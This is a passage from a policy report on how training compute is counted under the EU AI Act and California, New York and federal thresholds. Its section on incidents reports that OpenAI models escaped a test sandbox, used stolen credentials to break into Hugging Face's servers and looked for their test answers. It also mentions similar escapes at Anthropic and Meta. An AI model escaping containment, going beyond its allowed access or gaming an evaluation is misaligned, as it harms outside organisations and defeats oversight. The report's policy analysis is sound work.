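| Training a teacher model for distillation, or a reward model | No |
| Evaluations, including tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, but none of it counts if the experiment fails and the developer discards them all. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this exemption lets a developer publish a synthetic dataset and then leave out the compute used to generate it.

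The exclusion for teacher models covers the computation used to train them. It doesn't mention the computation used to run them on the student's data, which appears to count under the general rule because it produces the signals the student learns from.

### A run near the line

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. One trillion of these are private synthetic text, selected from 4 trillion that an earlier model of the same size generated. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer uses half of them for updates. The guidelines don't name such attempts, but the rule on private synthetic data seems to apply because the attempts are text generated for training the model.

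| Work | Tokens processed | FLOP per token | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 trillion | 6 × 100 billion | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic text | 4 trillion | 2 × 100 billion | 8 × 10^23 |
| Generating attempts | 2 trillion | 2 × 100 billion | 4 × 10^23 |
| Updates from attempts | 1 trillion | 6 × 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The total is 10 per cent below the threshold. Leaving out the discarded text and attempts would give 8.2 × 10^24 operations, and counting only pretraining would give 7.2 × 10^24.

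With a margin of 30 per cent, an estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP covers a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 has a range that includes the 10^25 threshold. Under the guidelines, providers compare the estimate itself with the threshold, so a provider at 9.0 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify the Commission just because the top of its range exceeds 10^25. But a provider that knows the true total exceeds 10^25 must notify, even if a lower estimate would be within the margin.

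The 30 per cent margin is also narrow compared with the average difference of 1.4 times between the two formulas. When two estimates differ by that much, a provider that reports the higher one is just within the margin, because the other is about 29 per cent lower, but a provider that reports the lower one is outside it, because the other is 40 per cent higher.

Now suppose the developer starts from its GPU-hours instead. Its records show 16.5 million hours on H100s, training in 16-bit:

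| Work | H100-hours (millions) | Utilisation | Include? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.0 | 40% | Yes |
| Generating synthetic text | 2.2 | 10% | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.5 | 5% | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | – | No |
| Evaluations | 0.5 | – | No |
| Training a small reward model | 0.3 | – | No |

Applying the pretraining utilisation to all the hours gives 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer must remove the 3.8 million hours for failed experiments, evaluations and training the reward model, which reduces the estimate to 1.8 × 10^25. This is still twice the operation count, because utilisation was much lower outside pretraining. Only with a separate utilisation for each kind of work does the estimate fall to about 9 × 10^24. (Running the reward model also counts under the general rule, but with 10 billion parameters it would add less than 1 per cent.)

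Recomputation takes place during the hours that count, so a developer can't exclude it by subtracting hours. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass during pretraining, they would execute another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a developer that measured the chips' activity would report 1.14 × 10^25 in total. The developer must instead use the 40 per cent utilisation, which excludes the repeated operations.

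The unclear rule on teachers could decide whether the total exceeds 10^25. If a teacher with a trillion active parameters had scored 600 billion of the training tokens, running it would have taken 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Including this would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25. The computation used to train the teacher is probably far larger, but it would still not count.

### When another company modifies the model

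If the developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP later adds 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission. A different company could do the same reinforcement learning without becoming a provider under the Act, because the Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

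For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the operations that contribute directly to parameter updates. The example model took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP on that basis, so the limit for a company modifying it is 2.6 × 10^24. A company that used 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for updates would become the provider. It would also have to count the compute already used for the starting parameters, which would bring the cumulative total to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP and require the company to notify.

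If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. This can be much stricter than the normal rule. For the example model, the limit would be about 80 times lower. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10^25.

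The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, and it wanted to treat models equally regardless of their number of parameters. For further training of a dense model, the parameter count cancels out, so a third of the original compute corresponds to a third of the original tokens. This is 5.2 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and 12 trillion for Model E in the Commission's annex, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The limit in tokens is therefore the same for models trained on the same amount of text, but it allows much more modification of small models that were trained on a very large amount of text.

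A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for that class. The Commission believes few modifications currently reach the one-third limit, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

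### Where the JRC study would count differently

Erben and colleagues, whose JRC study doesn't represent the Commission's position, would count an operation if it updates the final model's parameters directly or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Attempts in reinforcement learning would count because the model generates them as it learns. They recommend excluding reusable synthetic text, although they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation. In the example, their rule would reduce the total from 9.0 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^24.

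Their main reason is that a developer can store synthetic text and use it to train many models, just as it can with text written by people. They also want the same rules to apply to companies that generate data and companies that buy it. The Commission's rule partly does this because it covers any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. But a buyer may have no way to find out how much computation the seller used.

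Erben and colleagues also object that developers discard different shares of what they generate, so the number of samples in a dataset doesn't show how much computation went into generating it. This is a serious problem for bought data, but much less so for data a developer generated itself, because the developer can record every token, including those it discards.

Erben and colleagues would count the compute for a merged model differently depending on how the developer combines the models. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three copies and trains each on different data with another 1.5 × 10^24. If the developer averages the copies' parameters, Erben and colleagues would count the base model's training once and add the further training of all three copies, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. If the developer uses the copies as experts in a mixture-of-experts model,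 they would count only the copy with the largest total, including the base model's training, which is 7.5 × 10^24. The Commission includes the training of all the combined parameters in both cases, so both models would exceed the threshold.

Erben and colleagues argue that only the largest total should count because combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. Adding up all the models' compute, on this view, would overstate the result and could discourage a useful technique. However, they admit that a developer could exploit their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule prevents this but sometimes counts computation that adds little capability.

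They would also require both formulas and average the results, whereas the Commission accepts one. The main text of their study recommends the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean. If the developer in the example reported 9.0 × 10^24 from its operation count and 1.8 × 10^25 from its hours at 40 per cent utilisation, the geometric mean would be 1.3 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean 1.2 × 10^25. Either would put the model above the threshold, because averaging keeps about half of the error caused by the poor utilisation figure.

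To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of minor work that adds up to less than 20 per cent of the total. Near the threshold, this could leave out the operations that put a model over it. In the example, reinforcement learning is 11 per cent of the total, and leaving it out would lower the estimate to 8.0 × 10^24.

They disagree with the current law most over the threshold, which they would raise to 10^26 FLOP. They want the Commission to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. Their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP, which is too wide a range for planning staffing. Raising the threshold would remove the presumption for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if the company's statement about their compute is accurate. The Commission could still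 designate those models individually.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The unit's size gives some weight to the JRC study's concern about capacity.

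The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have checked already whether their models meet the general-purpose and systemic-risk criteria. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The office also opened a whistleblower channel.

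The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that they delay the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. None of these changes affects the 10^25 threshold.

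*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. This first major test of the new powers depends on whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, not on a compute estimate. Under the guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally can count as being on the EU market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model still in testing may meet neither condition, however many operations its training took.

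## American laws and bills and the models below 10^26 operations

American lawmakers mostly use a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable general-purpose, or "frontier", models, and all three set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A draft bill in Congress uses the same number. But Anthropic says most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train, and it has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25.

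### A provisional figure from 2023

The number comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. Developers above the line had to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government. The order had separate lines for biology and for computing clusters:

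| What the order covered | Line |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations |
| A cluster of connected machines in one data centre | theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

These figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The lower threshold for biology could cover specialised models that are small by the standards of general-purpose models.

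The order's threshold for clusters is a speed, 10^20 operations per second, but the order didn't specify the number format. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed in 16-bit, but only about 51,000 in 8-bit. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's cluster, 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, is entirely below the threshold in 16-bit and mostly above it in 8-bit. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

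No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was trained with about a fifth of that. The Center sees no strong technical basis for the number. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but by then California legislators had adopted the figure.

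California's first attempt was the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so any fine-tuning above that threshold would also have exceeded the cost threshold.

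Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security" about control of the technology. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

| Law or bill | Compute line | Other size test | Status |
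|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, in California's wording since March 2026 | Dropped its $100 million compute-cost floor | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26, matching California | – | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26, matching California | – | House discussion draft |

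New York's original version also covered distilled models. The March 2026 amendments narrowed the law by removing that clause and broadened it by removing the $100 million cost floor. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations each year, as Erben and colleagues estimate, that cost would fall below $100 million in a little over a year, and the floor would have begun to exempt models just above the compute threshold. Without the distillation clause, a small model that learned from a frontier model is outside the law unless its own training passes 10^26 operations.

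### What SB 53 counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". This total includes computing power for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier model.

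This rule matters for developers that release several models on a shared base. Suppose the base used 7 × 10^25 FLOP and each of three successive versions adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Their totals are 8.2 × 10^25, 9.4 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. Only the third exceeds 10^26 and counts as a frontier model, although each round of reinforcement learning used the same amount of compute.

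The statute does not address most other questions about how to count compute, whereas the European Commission's guidelines cover synthetic data, recomputation, failed experiments and the permitted margin of error. According to the law journal article, no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and estimates usually include only the final pretraining run.

Take a developer that uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, including 8 × 10^24 for generating attempts. It uses another 10^25 to generate synthetic text. To save memory, its chips also repeat the whole forward pass during pretraining. The total depends on how the developer reads "computing power":

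| Operations included | Total |
|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Updates and reinforcement-learning attempts | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| The same, counting a multiply-add as one operation | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Updates, attempts and synthetic text | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| All of these and the repeated forward passes | 1.43 × 10^26 |

The second row seems closest to the wording, because generating attempts is part of the computing for reinforcement learning. But a developer could defend the first row, and the definition doesn't rule out the third. Outsiders would have trouble challenging the choice, because the public report that SB 53 requires when a developer releases a frontier model doesn't have to include training compute.

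SB 1047 would have given regulators another source of evidence in compute providers, whose billing records could confirm the length and size of a run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill placed duties on these providers as well as on developers, while SB 53 and New York's law cover only developers.

### Which developers and models the law reaches

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short report when it releases such a model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a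 safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from using its models internally.

To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. On the most natural reading, a startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not qualify, however much it changes the model. The EU's one-third rule, by contrast, can make such a company a provider.

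Most of the duties apply model by model. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a report for a model it trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require incident reports about such smaller models. Anthropic could therefore be subject to the law because of its largest models while most of its 2026 releases fall outside it.

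Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they addressed opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust the bill's scope by updating its definition of a large developer. An earlier committee analysis had said this power would keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements".

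The legislature must pass a new law to change the numbers in SB 53. The Center for Data Innovation notes that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, while the European Commission can amend its threshold directly. The California Department of Technology's form for public comments, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, has separate headings for the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also treats which companies the law covers as a question California still has to settle as it implements the law.

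### The federal dispute over 10^25

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would set the federal threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also cover models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25. It would probably cover many of Anthropic's own models too, although the company's statement gives only an upper limit for their compute. DeepSeek-V3, at 3 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below both thresholds, even though it matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B in DeepSeek's tests.

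David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objected on 30 November 2026 that a threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers. According to EconoTimes, he argued that large companies can absorb such costs more easily, so the rules could protect them from competitors. He had earlier argued that smaller, more focused models put pressure on the leading companies by being cheaper and faster.

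The concern has some basis in Reflection AI's Beam. Its pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its reinforcement learning used 7.1 million GPU-hours on chips faster than the H100. If those chips ran at more than about 12 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer like this could be just above or just below Anthropic's threshold, and would need separate records for each stage of training to find out.

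How much this would cost depends on the duties that apply above the compute line. Under a two-tier law like California's, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue would only have to provide a short report on each model and notice of serious incidents. Testing every model for its ability to help with a biological attack would be a much heavier burden. Sacks's objection is therefore at least as much a reason to limit the duties of smaller firms as to raise the line.

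Keeping the line at 10^26 has a drawback too, because by Anthropic's account it would leave out most of the company's 2026 models.

### Incidents outside California's law

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had turned off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and look for the answers to their test.

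State officials concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The threshold is based on harm rather than compute. According to KQED, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so someone could argue that the exception for evaluations doesn't apply to an escape. But the incident would still have to involve deception and point to a risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in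 damage. Lowering the compute threshold would not change either condition.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, a proposal that also doesn't focus on the compute threshold. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the OpenAI hack.

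In November 2026, California published the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and have plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

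McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says the report found that the 10^26 line alone left some incidents out of scope. The governor's list of recommendations does not mention the compute line, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this. The claim is plausible for some cases. If one of the models that escaped at Anthropic was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the company had no duty to report the escape, however much harm it caused. But the best-documented case, the Hugging Face hack, fell outside the reporting rules for a different reason.

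### The case for a first filter

The dispute over the number is partly about what a compute threshold is for. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that it should work as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. The results of that examination would determine what the developer has to do. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, while benchmark scores and user numbers are available only later. Compute also correlates with capability, outsiders can verify it to some extent, and its cost keeps most small developers below the threshold.

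Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, applies this argument to dangers that have not yet appeared, such as a model that gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Regulators would test every model trained at an unprecedented scale, restrict only those that proved dangerous, and raise the threshold if none did. The article adds that leading models had come in waves, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 roughly equal in both capability and compute.

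Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as compute increases, which is another reason to examine the largest models first. The law journal article gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3, where scores stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then rose well above chance. Critics reply that such jumps come from marking each answer as either right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. The article responds that a nearly correct answer is often useless, so the jump matters in practice. Researchers found the 2 × 10^22 figure only after training the models, however, so sudden jumps do not help a legislator choose a threshold in advance.

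### The case that the relationship is unstable

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation during use can improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Hooker points to small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Falcon 180B on a public leaderboard.

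That comparison relies mainly on parameter counts. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. The parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, a ratio of about five. The example still supports Hooker's argument, because the model with less compute did better, but the gap is much smaller when measured in compute rather than parameters.

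Changes in method explain many such cases. The law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate has held since October 2023, developers now need only about 6 × 10^24 operations to match a model that would have needed 10^26 then. The 10^26 line therefore corresponds to much greater capability today than when Biden signed the order. The calculation is rough because improvements differ between tasks, but the 17-fold reduction is much larger than the uncertainty in a well-documented operation count.

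Transformer based its defence on the observation that the leading language models had consistently used the most compute. By late 2026 this pattern was no longer reliable, as OpenAI's o3 and some of that year's Claude models show. Heim and Koessler can reply that they always expected regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. This is a good defence of a filter that regulators revise, but a weaker defence of SB 53, whose threshold has not changed since 2023.

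A model's risk also depends on more than its capability. In the Hugging Face case, the same models would have been less dangerous with their filters on or in a better-isolated test environment, but their training compute would have been the same. The law journal article acknowledges this limit and recommends using the threshold to trigger further scrutiny rather than to measure harm.

### How many models each line would catch

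Better methods allow more capable models to be trained below a fixed compute threshold, but growing budgets also increase the number of models above it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90 per cent confidence for each range. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would therefore roughly double the number of models it covers.

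The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. The Center objects that legislators intended the threshold for a handful of systems. It argues that covering many models imposes audits and paperwork on harmless ones and distracts from the few that need attention.

These forecasts depend partly on outside estimates of training compute. If outsiders have been overestimating the compute used for Anthropic's models, as Anthropic says, the true number of models above 10^26 operations could be lower. The forecasts also assume that developers keep spending more on individual runs, but OpenAI chose to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

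### What better counting would fix

Clear rules could settle whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two, whether synthetic data counts, and whether a new model's total includes the compute used to train its base model. They could also stop developers from using the wrong peak speed or including recomputation. In the example for SB 53, such choices changed the total by a factor of 2.7. Any of them could cause a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to be misclassified.

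The gap in training compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B comes from better methods, so no counting rule would close it. Better counting of training compute would also not show how much computation a reasoning model uses to answer a question. The Center for Data Innovation points out that answering questions accounts for much of such a model's total compute. Users can get better results by letting a model work longer, without adding to its training compute.

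Distillation is harder to classify. If a law counted the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, every student of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model would exceed the 10^26 threshold. The law would then cover a small model that had inherited dangerous abilities, but also a weak one that had learned only to summarise emails. If the law left out the teacher's compute, it could miss the dangerous model. Legislators would need to test the student, or at least look at which abilities the developer tried to transfer.

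### Lower lines and moving lines

Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 would cover more of today's capable models, but models below it would also become more capable as algorithms improve. If algorithms double the effect of compute every nine months, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about two and a half years of progress. A lower threshold also puts more mid-sized developers close to it, where a 30 per cent error in the compute estimate can decide whether the law applies.

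Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date. A rule that includes every model within a factor of ten of that run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a much steadier number than under either fixed threshold. Hooker favours a threshold that changes with the field.

However, regulators would have to know how much compute the largest run used. If that run were GPT-4.5, the 80 per cent range calculated from its cluster and dates, 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, would put the line anywhere from 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Competitors could not work out whether they were covered, so a regulator would have to collect confidential totals and publish a figure in advance. One very large run could also raise the line for everyone, and if it used inefficient methods, more capable models could fall outside the law.

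### Capability tests

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a regularly updated definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would address the risk more directly, and would treat two equally capable models alike even if one was trained with a tenth of the compute. The EU AI Act already uses capability as its main criterion, and uses compute only to create a presumption of high capability.

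A capability test can be run only once there is a model to test, so developers cannot use it to learn before training which duties will apply. That is a serious drawback if a model can do harm before its release, as in July 2026. Developers could test intermediate versions during training, but a law would still need another criterion to determine who must do so. Transformer adds that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would cost startups far more than a compute threshold would, and that most of the tests would find nothing.

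SB 53 already combines compute and capability criteria. Compute and revenue determine which companies need a safety framework, and the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, which are hard to compare between companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

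### Criteria for companies

A law can also select companies and then cover all their advanced models. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several possible signs of a frontier company:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
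- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- more than 500 employees working on AI
- training above 10^26 operations, or a figure that a commission sets later

The proposal also has a separate capability requirement. Most of the company criteria come from accounts and payrolls, which auditors already know how to check. An error in estimating utilisation, or a new way of training with fewer operations, would not affect these criteria. A research-spending test would count spending on experiments and synthetic data, which a single model's compute total can leave out.

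*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, was more sceptical of general company-level thresholds. It considered training compute the most attractive threshold based on the cost of development, but recommended combining it with other measures in most cases. A large company may use AI only for narrow, low-risk products, while a small laboratory could develop something dangerous. A revenue threshold also takes effect late, because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year and a well-funded laboratory can train a large model before it sells anything. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a laboratory earlier.

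If SB 53 applied its framework duties to every general-purpose model of a company that passed such a test, it would cover Anthropic's models below 10^26 operations without changing the compute threshold. Compute would still be useful for finding companies with little revenue but very large training runs.
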